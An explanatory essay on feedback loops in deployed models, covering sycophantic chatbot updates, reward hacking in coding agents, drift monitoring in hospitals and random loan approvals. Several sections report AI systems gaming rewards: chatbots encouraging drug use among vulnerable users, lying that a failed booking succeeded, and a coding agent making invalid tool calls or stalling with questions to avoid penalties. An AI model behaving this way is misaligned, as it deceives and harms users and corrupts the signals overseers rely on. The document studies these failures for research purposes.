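The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting the problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people use the model. If flattery earns more thumbs-up, it improves both the training reward and the test result. The manager who approved a credit model because of its 1.4% bad-loan rate also relied on evidence from inside the feedback loop. The impressions of OpenAI's testers came from outside the loop, but the company gave them less weight.

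The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

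OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes and their known limitations. It is sensible that these promises cover release decisions as well as training, because a better reward would still have flaws that nobody had predicted.

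In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help when people discover that advice was bad, for example because a business plan fails, but it would help less when they never find out or blame something else.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to user approval, a comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. Their measure of approval was the Love reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one.

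The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10% to give the model enough to learn from. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, all based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each version had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Finally, they randomly assigned real users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

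| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Training on approval clearly increased approval. Hearts rose from about 100 per 100,000 messages to 110 and 128. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if every prompt were independent, although one user may send many.

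But the chatbot's helpfulness, as scored by a reward model trained on experts' preferences, fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one.

The goodbyes show how reward hacking starts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often react at the end of a pleasant conversation. The goodbye was a sign of a satisfied user and probably not the cause of the satisfaction, but the reward model could not distinguish the two. The aggressive version began to end conversations for no reason and sometimes said goodbye at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but goodbyes nearly tripled in the moderate one.

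The reward model had seemed very accurate beforehand, since its average scores for ten earlier chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But nobody had trained those chatbots to get hearts. A goodbye is a fairly reliable sign of satisfaction, but it becomes less reliable once training makes a model say goodbye more often. Han and colleagues also found the reward model poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so it offered little protection against false but cheerful answers.

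They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to later use. New users who gave hearts at a rate ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. But people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often, so this doesn't show that earning extra hearts keeps users. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users have few ways to check an answer.

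For future work, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer meets a minimum standard of helpfulness. In a weighted sum, enough predicted hearts can make up for an unhelpful answer. The minimum would prevent this, although the helpfulness standard would still be open to reward hacking.

### When a few users reward harm

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on approval can also lead a chatbot to treat users differently and target harm at a small group. Their simulated users were other language models, which rated each answer from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, retrained the chatbot on both groups, and collected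 new conversations.

The chatbot was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and ordinary safety training. The experiments drew on about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage it |
| Help with a booking | Apparent success, after the booking tool had failed | Lie that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
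| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Not every user in a therapy-style conversation would reward encouragement to use drugs, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did. When only 2% of users rewarded such answers, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their profiles, which described them as gullible or dependent. It encouraged these users' harmful wishes and gave everybody else appropriate advice.

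Targeting vulnerable users can raise the average reward even when they are a small share of all users. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable, and that encouragement gains one point with each of them and loses one point with anybody else. Encouraging everybody changes the average reward by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, encouraging nobody leaves it at 0, and encouraging only the vulnerable users raises it by 0.02. The other users' good judgment therefore protects them but not the vulnerable group. In an A/B test, the targeted version would look slightly better than the safe version, which encourages nobody.

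The chatbot can learn to target vulnerable users even when their profiles don't mention gullibility. In one variant, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to users who liked red. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It gave harmful encouragement in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users, and mistakenly in 20% of those with others.

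Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training helped in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about success and instead earned approval more subtly, by nudging users away from booking, which the second model often failed to detect.

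A developer relying on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity would also have been falsely reassured. Scores often barely changed after the harmful training, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, they no longer differed from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores in the therapy setting without making the chatbot safer there.

The study had no real users, and some of its settings were artificial. For example, the booking tool always failed, and the risky choices always turned out well. The study shows that targeting can arise, but not how often it does. Harmful behaviour also increased in larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. Georgetown Law cites a New York Times investigation that found several cases in which ChatGPT had encouraged conspiratorial or delusional thinking. These cases show that vulnerable users exist, but not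 that the model had learned from ratings whom to target.

### A new coding model every five hours

A programmer can run code and see whether it works, so reactions to code should be harder to win by flattery. In March 2026, Cursor described how it uses them to train Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands on a user's behalf. (SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build by early December, as Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, reported.) According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company can release a new checkpoint, or saved version of the model, as often as every five hours. Each cycle has five steps:

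1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust the model's parameters and applies the changes.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant losses in performance.
5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint to users.

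The speed matters because the standard training method needs user reactions to the version of the model it is about to change. Reactions to an older checkpoint describe behaviour that may no longer occur, and training on them can strengthen a habit beyond the point where it helps.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so these figures are only moderate evidence. The shorter delay is the hardest to fake because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Part of the reward comes from the agent's edits, so the first result may miss some of the same problems that the reward misses.

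Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking. In one, Composer, which uses tools to read files and run commands, learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples could not receive a negative reward. If the reward were 1 for success and -1 for failure, an invalid call worth 0 would be the better choice whenever the chance of success was below 50%. The model was creating selective labels by removing its likely failures from the data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

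In the second case, Composer learned to ask the user for clarification instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

The simplified reward for Tab also gives 0 for doing nothing, which works well because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But when a programmer asks Composer for an edit and gets another question, they are still waiting for the edit. Whether inaction should get a neutral reward depends on what the user loses by it, which can't be determined from the record of accepted and rejected code.

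### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want to get something done and will object. If the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model, and each attempted hack becomes a "bug report" that helps Cursor improve the training.

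The GPT-4o case is a counterexample to the general argument. Real users in the A/B test liked the version that OpenAI soon withdrew. The argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, which is in doubt. A model that breaks a tool call fails to give the user what they asked for, but one that praises a bad plan pleases the user, who may never learn that the praise was wrong.

Still, the GPT-4o case gives the argument some support, because user feedback helped OpenAI recognise the problem within about two days of the full release. But by then the update had reached everybody, and the ratings in the earlier trial had been favourable. Complaints, news coverage and experts' impressions can reveal a problem that average ratings don't show.

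Cursor's second case supports the same conclusion. Monitoring the share of responses with edits revealed that the model was avoiding them. The reward didn't reveal this, because it favoured avoiding edits. Real users can expose cheating if the developer also monitors measures that training doesn't try to raise.

The argument is strongest for faults that users notice quickly. When Jackson and colleagues wrote, Composer typically received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Code with a security flaw may run without trouble for months, and it would count as a kept edit all that time. A five-hour cycle could produce more than 100 checkpoints in a month, so many versions might learn from the flawed code before anybody found the flaw.

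Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. But one verdict on a long task gives little information about each step. Cursor says of its later model, Composer 2.5, that one failed tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. It therefore inserts a written hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake. The hint makes the wrong tool less likely and a valid one more likely, and Cursor trains the model towards those new probabilities for that step alone. This shows the model what to do differently and doesn't depend on the user noticing the error.

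### Learning from the code that users keep

Developers can also use the user's finished work as a label. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for CodeBuddy, a coding assistant that more than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud use each day. When the assistant suggests code, the system records the text before and after the cursor. Once the user moves on, the system treats whatever is now between those two pieces of text as the right answer. A second language model trims this to the part the user needed at the time, and further checks remove faulty or unsafe examples.

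The finished code contains more information than a thumbs-down because it shows what the user wanted instead. Training on it also makes flattery useless, since the model learns to reproduce the code rather than to please anyone.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that users inside the company accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, the new version had an acceptance rate of 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for a version trained without this data. Acceptance rose in every major programming language. This is some of the best evidence that user feedback can improve a model in real use, but the internal figures don't come from a controlled test. Dong and colleagues kept improving the system during those months, and users may have changed how they worked.

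The acceptance rate rose by 39%, while the share of code that the assistant wrote rose by only about 9%, from 35.2% to 38.3%. The training data included examples in which the right answer was to suggest nothing. As with Tab, part of the rise in acceptance may therefore have come from holding back poor suggestions.

The method still depends on what users notice. If somebody accepts a suggestion with a hidden bug, retraining treats the buggy code as the right answer, just as it does an email label that nobody corrected. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that kept code may be a "compromise", such as a quick workaround, and call for a more rigorous check of its quality. Their main measure, the acceptance rate, can't provide that check because it counts any accepted suggestion as a success, even a bad one.

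Smaller deployments produce little feedback. An assistant running on someone's own computer may get only one reaction per task, and few users want to rate several attempts at the same job. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, found that reinforcement learning from a single rated attempt leaves better approaches undiscovered. In their method, the agent makes further attempts in a saved copy of the task and scores them itself, with the user's one reaction as a reference point. They analyse when the benefit of the extra attempts outweighs the errors in the agent's scores. Those scores bring the model's own judgment back into its training data, so an error the user overlooked could spread to every new attempt.

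## Telling real drift from the model's own effect

Two simulations with records from hospitals in Perth, Australia, show how much accuracy a model can lose if nobody retrains it.

### What retraining gains when nobody acts on the model

In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026), Williams, Sinha and colleagues tested retraining schedules on 409,307 visits to a children's emergency department. Their model estimates each child's chance of admission from what is known at triage, the first assessment on arrival. The sum of these chances forecasts how many beds the hospital will need that day. They trained the model on one year of records and replayed the next five in order, comparing nine retraining schedules with a model they never retrained. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission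 prediction* (2026), Williams, Sinha and colleagues ran a similar six-year replay for a hospital that treats adults and children.

Both studies report AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks patients. The Brier score also depends on the size of each prediction. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, which is 1 for admission and 0 for discharge. A 30% prediction therefore scores 0.49 if the patient is admitted and 0.09 if not. Expected calibration error is calculated by grouping similar predictions, comparing each group's average prediction with the share of its patients who were admitted, and averaging the gaps. Lower is better for both the Brier score and expected calibration error.

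| Hospital and schedule | AUC | Brier score | Calibration error | Daily bed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's, never retrained | 0.822 | 0.123 | 0.052 | 7.7 |
| Children's, weekly | 0.843 | 0.113 | 0.031 | 2.6 |
| Mixed, never retrained | 0.875 | 0.119 | 0.047 | 7.4 |
| Mixed, half-yearly | 0.893 | 0.105 | 0.026 | 4.0 |
| Mixed, quarterly | 0.892 | 0.105 | 0.028 | 4.5 |

The two studies average bed error differently, so it is comparable only within a hospital.

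Retraining improves the predictions for individual patients only modestly. Both versions of the children's model are useful, because they beat the Brier score of about 0.16 that would come from giving every child the overall admission rate of 20%. But errors in the same direction add up across patients. If a model underestimates every child's chance of admission by 5 percentage points, its forecast for a day with 190 visits will be more than 9 beds too low. By 2024, the model that was never retrained was off by an average of 10.6 beds a day, compared with 1.8 for the model retrained weekly. The hospital admitted about 38 children a day.

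Retraining more often brought little further benefit. Monthly retraining gave a bed error of 2.7, not significantly different from that of weekly retraining, and used a quarter of the computing. At the mixed hospital, quarterly and half-yearly retraining did equally well. Bed error there rose over the years even with retraining, perhaps because each new version learned from all the data since 2016, so recent changes carried little weight. Dropping old data might have helped, and would have been safer here than in the policing example because there was no feedback loop to speed up.

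The researchers tested both models by replaying old records. No doctor or bed manager saw a prediction, so neither model could influence care or the admissions used as labels. The gains therefore came from following real changes, including Western Australia's first large COVID-19 wave in early 2022. The studies are good evidence for retraining on labels the model hasn't influenced, but if staff acted on the predictions, the gain could be smaller or even become a loss.

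### How an organisation detects drift

The quickest check compares the inputs a model receives now with those in its training data, because it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. A common measure is the population stability index. An analyst divides a feature into categories and calculates

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the old share of cases in category i and qᵢ is the new share. If the share of patients arriving by ambulance rises from 20% to 40%, the index is 0.2 × ln 2 + (−0.2) × ln 0.75, or about 0.20. By convention, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 means moderate drift and a higher one means substantial drift. At the mixed hospital in Perth, the index for patients' main complaint exceeded 0.25 in all but one quarter.

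The index measures one feature at a time. To look for changes in combinations of features, an analyst can train a second model to tell old records from new ones. An AUC near 0.5 means the model can't tell them apart. At the children's hospital, such a model had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99 from 2022 onwards.

Input checks can catch faults that people would otherwise miss. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case at Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, where measurements of a blood enzyme slowly drifted from their earlier level after a laboratory changed its test kit in March 2023. Within 18 months, the drift would have changed the predicted risk of hospitalisation by more than 0.1 percentage points for almost 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. The effect was small because the enzyme had little weight in the model.

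It is hard to predict which changes will matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Its monitor detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, but not when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive version of another test. The results also depended on the time window. The monitor found no shift when it treated the pandemic as a single period, but found one in April 2020 when it used a 14-day window.

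An input check can't detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. If a new bacterial strain makes sepsis deadlier, patients may look the same on arrival but die more often. Detecting this requires outcomes, which take time. A model that predicts readmission within 30 days can't be fully checked on this week's patients until next month, and a lender that defines a bad loan as three months of missed payments must wait longer.

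Once outcomes arrive, analysts compare them with the predictions. They need a rule for separating drift from chance, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every week, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small gaps that persist:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + E(t) − O(t) − k).

Here E(t) is the number of outcomes the model expected in week t, O(t) is the number recorded, and k is an allowance for small gaps. The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a control limit. Suppose 100 patients a week have a predicted 40% risk of septic shock, the allowance is 5 cases and the limit is 20:

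| Week | Expected | Recorded | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 42 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 33 | 2 |
| 3 | 40 | 41 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 24 | 11 |
| 5 | 40 | 23 | 23 (alarm) |

The low count in week 2 has no lasting effect, but two low weeks in a row trigger the alarm. This chart detects only predictions that are too high, so detecting those that are too low requires a second chart with the signs reversed. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) set the limit by simulating many series in which nothing has changed and choosing a value that only a fixed share of them, such as 10%, would ever cross. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a calibration monitor that also controls false alarms under continuous checking. After an alarm, the monitor's histogram shows the direction of the drift.

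### Why an alarm doesn't reveal its cause

The chart would look the same whether fewer patients were at risk from week 4 onwards or doctors had begun to act on the model and prevented 16 cases a week. Retraining is right in the first case, but in the second it would suppress warnings that help doctors prevent cases. A longer series or a better-chosen limit would make it more certain that there was a drop, but wouldn't show what caused it.

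Real monitoring data can be just as ambiguous. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. For the model that predicts readmission, the ratio of actual to expected readmissions seemed to fall in the final year. Either the hospital was preventing more readmissions or the model had started to overestimate the risk.

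The other model flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who had either within 30 days. In February 2021, that number jumped to 136 because the hospital had begun to use the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, it was still about 22. The model hadn't deteriorated, so retraining it in response to the jump would have addressed the wrong problem.

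The absence of an alarm doesn't rule out a feedback loop either, because a reinforcing loop can reduce a model's measured error, as in the house price example. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) tested two standard drift detectors on simulated data in which predictions attracted more cases of the same kind. The detector that monitors for rising error failed in every setting because the loop didn't raise the error. The one that monitors the inputs usually detected the change when the model caused it, but it would have responded the same way to an outside cause.

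Gower-Winter and colleagues propose an experiment in which the system ignores the model for some cases and assigns predictions in a checkerboard pattern. It might predict approval for low-income applicants and refusal for high-income ones, then swap the two every 1,000 cases. If the mix of applicants keeps changing when the predictions swap, the predictions are probably causing it, because outside changes are unlikely to follow that schedule.

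The method detected nearly all but the weakest simulated effects in data on loans and water quality. It failed on credit card data in which only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. False alarms occurred in up to 20% of runs without any feedback, and an outside change that coincided with a swap could also cause errors. The method has to run before the system settles, because a loop at a stable point no longer changes the data. No real dataset with known feedback was available for testing. The greatest obstacle is that the system must deliberately give some people wrong predictions, which could be acceptable on a film website but not in a sepsis ward.

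### Comparing treated and untreated patients

A hospital may be able to find the cause from records of who received treatment. In the sepsis example, doctors treated 80 of the 100 patients who had a score of 40%. The two explanations for the 24 recorded cases predict different results in the two groups:

| Explanation | Shock among 80 treated | Shock among 20 untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
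| Risk is still 40%, and treatment halves it | 16 (20%) | 8 (40%) | 24 |
| Risk has fallen to 24%, and treatment does nothing | 19 (24%) | 5 (24%) | 24 |

If 40% of the untreated patients go into shock, the model's score is still right and the hospital should not change it. If only 24% do, the score is out of date.

This comparison assumes that, among patients with the same score, the doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to the risk a patient would face without treatment. Statisticians call this conditional exchangeability. It fails if doctors act on a sign of risk that is missing from the model's data, such as a patient's grey skin. Suppose the 80 patients they treat would have had a 45% risk without treatment, and the 20 they leave untreated have a 20% risk. The average is still 40%, so the model is right, but judged by the untreated group alone, it appears to predict twice the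 true risk. If staff record the signs that influenced their decision, analysts can compare patients who have the same signs as well as the same score, but they can't verify from the records that no other sign mattered.

The comparison is also unreliable when few patients go untreated. If the true risk had fallen to 24%, there would still be about a one in twelve chance of seeing 8 or more cases among 20 untreated patients. A hospital would need to combine several weeks of data before trusting the comparison, and the more closely its doctors follow the model, the longer that takes.

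### Monitoring a model that changes treatment

Feng and colleagues built their 2022 method on this idea. It applies a CUSUM chart to untreated patients only and checks outcomes at each level of predicted risk. The overall error rate would be misleading, because untreated patients are mostly low-risk and the mix changes as doctors' trust in the model rises or falls.

The method provably remains valid under either of two assumptions. The first is conditional exchangeability, and the second is that any difference in risk between untreated patients and the rest stays constant over time at each score. In the example with the grey skin, untreated patients have a risk 20 points below the average. If their rate of shock later falls from 20% to 12%, the average risk without treatment must also have fallen by 8 points, from 40% to 32%. The chart can then detect a change in risk even though it can't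 show the level. But doctors who suspect that a model has deteriorated may start to rely more on their own judgment, which changes the difference just when the chart is most needed. In a simulation of this worst case, the chance of detecting the drift fell by 30%.

Doctors' trust in the model can also hide drift. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the drift mainly affected high-risk patients, alarms came much later, because few of those patients remained untreated. When the drift affected low-risk patients just as much, trust made little difference to their timing.

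Retraining during monitoring also delayed the alarm. After a large change, the median alarm came 80 patients later than for a fixed model. After a small change, fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm, because the updates often restored the calibration first. This is good as long as the monitoring and the retraining use different patients. Monitoring untreated patients should also expose a harmful update. For example, if retraining lowered the sepsis score to 24%, 40% of untreated patients would still go into shock.

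The researchers also tested the method on a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using old records of 2,434 patients in San Francisco. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun in May. By then the hospital had altered how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus may have affected patients' health. Investigators would still have had to find the cause, because the chart only estimated when the change began.

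In a later study, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared six procedures for a simulated readmission model that prompts follow-up appointments. They tested three standards, each with data from ordinary care and from patients whose treatment was randomised:

- the model's predictions must be right often enough on average;
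- they must be right often enough in each of several chosen subgroups;
- its predicted risks must not be too extreme in any subgroup.

The first two standards correct for treatment by weighting. If doctors leave 20% of patients with a given score untreated, each untreated patient counts as five, so the 8 cases of shock in the sepsis example become 40 per 100. But if doctors leave only 2% untreated, each counts as 50, and a single case can change the result a lot. The third standard doesn't need weights, and it was consistently the most likely to detect the drift.

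A simple check that ignored treatment was the fastest to raise an alarm when the drift affected everybody, but only because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped when doctors began using it. In other settings, the check was among the slowest.

Randomising treatment sped up detection when the drift affected outcomes under the treatment doctors seldom chose, but slowed it when the drift affected outcomes under the common one. Feng and colleagues conclude that the third standard with ordinary data is a reasonable choice for this model. However, their simulated doctors based their decisions on recorded information, as the method assumes. Where doctors rely on unrecorded signs, a hospital has a stronger reason to withhold the model's output for a few randomly chosen patients.

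Both methods raise an alarm without estimating the model's current accuracy. Ansari and colleagues make this criticism and propose adding the prevented outcomes back in. If treatment lowers the risk of shock by 20 percentage points, and the model led doctors to treat 80% of flagged patients who would otherwise have gone untreated, it prevented 16 cases per 100 of them. Adding these to the 24 recorded cases gives the original 40.

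In simulations, the share of flagged patients who had the outcome appeared about 65% too low when the model raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, and the correction removed nearly all of this error. The correction doesn't require many untreated patients, since a hospital can estimate the treatment's effect before it deploys the model. But that estimate depends on an untestable assumption that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome. If the treatment later becomes more effective, the old estimate will be too small and the model will again seem to overestimate risk.

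Ansari and colleagues also point out that if a model affects care only through its alerts, it doesn't change outcomes among patients it didn't flag. The alerts therefore can't have caused a rise in shock among those patients.

### What to do after an alarm

Retraining should come after an investigation, as *High Time for Pathology AI* also recommends. The response depends on the cause:

| Finding | Response |
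|---|---|
| A data feed broke or a measurement changed | Repair or convert the data and keep the model |
| Staff use the model on a new group | Test it on that group, and limit its use if necessary |
| Untreated patients match the predictions, and treated ones do better | Leave the model alone |
| Untreated risk is off by a similar amount throughout | Recalibrate |
| Features relate to the outcome in a new way | Retrain on labels the model didn't influence |

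Technical faults are the best place to start because they are often easy to fix. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) proposes a diagram of how data flow through the system, with a way to calculate how much each possible source contributed to a change. The analyst first rules out internal faults, such as a program that misreads a file, and then asks whether an outside change is temporary or likely to last. A short service outage, for example, doesn't justify a new model. The method can attribute a change only to sources on the map, so for a deployed model the map should include the model's effect on treatment.

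Recalibration is the smallest change to the model itself. It raises, lowers or stretches all the scores without changing how they rank patients, and needs less data than full retraining. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends trying recalibration first. Davis and colleagues add that retraining on recent cases can overfit and may do no better than recalibration. If the model affects treatment, the new calibration should use outcomes among comparable untreated patients, because the outcome rate among all patients includes the benefit of treatment.

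Full retraining makes sense when the ranking itself has become wrong, but it carries its own risk. In *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that outlines blood vessels in eye scans. It worked on healthy eyes but failed on diseased ones, and training it on diseased eyes could have made it lose accuracy on healthy ones. Ong and colleagues find that academic medicine has no systematic science of when and how to retrain.

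Sometimes it is best to leave a model unchanged even though it has drifted. With enough patients, a chart can detect a drift too small to change any decision. A hospital may also use a model as a fixed standard to compare its results over time, as Vanderbilt does with its readmission model. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) notes that constant updating may be unsuitable for such comparisons. If the hospital prevents more readmissions and then recalibrates the model to match, the comparison no longer shows the improvement.

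Teams that retrain on a fixed schedule, such as monthly, do so without checking whether drift is real or caused by the model. That is reasonable for a bed forecast as long as the forecast has little influence on who gets admitted. Before retraining a sepsis alarm, somebody would have to separate the treated patients from the untreated ones.

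## Collecting outcomes the model did not choose

Comparing treated with untreated patients works only if some patients went untreated and the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. Otherwise, an organisation needs outcomes from cases that neither the model nor its users selected. It can get these by deciding some cases at random or by not using the model for some people.

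### Approving rejected applicants at random

Exploration means deliberately acting against the model's preference in some cases to learn what would have happened. Suppose a lender rejects 10,000 applicants, then picks 200 of them at random and approves their loans. Thirty default, so the estimated default rate among all the rejected applicants is 30/200, or 15%. The standard error is

√(0.15 × 0.85/200) ≈ 0.025,

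which gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 20%. Each of the 200 stands for 50 rejected applicants, so the 30 defaults represent about 1,500.

The lender has to use that weight of 50 when it retrains the model. Suppose it also accepted 10,000 applicants normally, and 500 of them defaulted. If it pools the records without weights, it gets 530 defaults in 10,200 loans, or 5.2%. With the weights, it gets 2,000 in 20,000, or 10%, which is the correct estimate for all applicants.

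The price depends mostly on how many of the 200 default. Kozodoi and colleagues calculate the average profit on a loan of size A, with interest rate i, as

(1 − d) × A(1 + i) + d × A(1 + i)(1 − L) − A,

where d is the default rate and L is the share the lender loses when a borrower defaults. They assume an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest, and if L is 50%, a repaid loan earns $65 and a default costs $155. The 170 good loans therefore bring in about $11,050 and the 30 bad ones cost $4,650. The lender makes $6,400 from its experiment and learns that it has been turning away profitable customers, since on these terms it breaks even at a default rate of about 30%.

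The lender could not have counted on that. If 120 of the 200 had defaulted, it would have lost $13,400 to confirm that its refusals were right. With loans of $37,500 on the same terms, it would have lost $1.34 million. The formula gives a loss of about $80 a loan for Monedo's random sample, in which 66% of loans went bad, or $158,000 for all 1,967. That figure is illustrative, because the assumed terms come from the American market and Monedo's ordinary loans would also lose money under those terms.

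Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many random approvals. The 15% is also an average across all 200 applicants, and estimates for smaller groups are less precise. If 20 of the 200 are freelancers and 3 of those default, the interval for freelancers runs from about 5% to 36%. The lender also has to wait months for the outcomes, and conditions may change in that time.

Approving applicants at random costs less when loans are small. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) describes a digital lender in Nigeria that automatically approved 4% of all new applicants between August 2019 and February 2020, whatever their credit score. The trial had 46,937 participants, about half of them in the automatically approved group. An applicant whose score was too low had a 4% chance of a loan, so each one who got a loan represents 25 such applicants. The lender also set the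 maximum size of the first loan at random, between about $2.75 and $35.75. This helps with a different part of the feedback loop, because the lender can tell whether larger loans cause more defaults or merely go to different people.

A lender can avoid the risk altogether by looking at how rejected applicants repaid other lenders, as Upstart did for its Model 25. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) follows the credit reports of approved and rejected applicants over time. More than 90% of the applicants had at least one loan product on their report, and about half had a car loan. Rejected applicants defaulted more often than approved ones on every type of product. This evidence is cheap to collect, but using it assumes that someone who defaults on a credit card would also have defaulted on the loan in question. It also leaves out people whom every lender refuses.

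### Weighting each case by its chance of selection

A lender can give rejected applicants different chances of approval, approving more of the near misses and fewer of the others, as long as it records each person's propensity, the probability with which the system chose the action it took. Inverse propensity weighting uses these records to correct for the unequal chances.

Let Yᵢ be the outcome applicant i would have with a loan (1 for default and 0 for repayment), let Aᵢ be 1 if the lender approves the loan and 0 if it doesn't, and let pᵢ be the probability of approval. For N applicants, the estimated default rate is

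(1/N) × Σ AᵢYᵢ/pᵢ.

An applicant contributes Yᵢ/pᵢ with probability pᵢ and nothing otherwise, so their expected contribution is

pᵢ × Yᵢ/pᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) × 0 = Yᵢ.

In any single draw, most applicants contribute nothing to the estimate. But the propensity cancels out when averaged over many draws, so the average estimate equals the default rate the lender would see if it approved everyone.

Here is the same lender with unequal chances:

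| Rejected applicants | Approved at random | Defaults | Weight | Estimated defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 near misses | 150 (3%) | 15 | 33.3 | 500 |
| 5,000 others | 50 (1%) | 15 | 100 | 1,500 |

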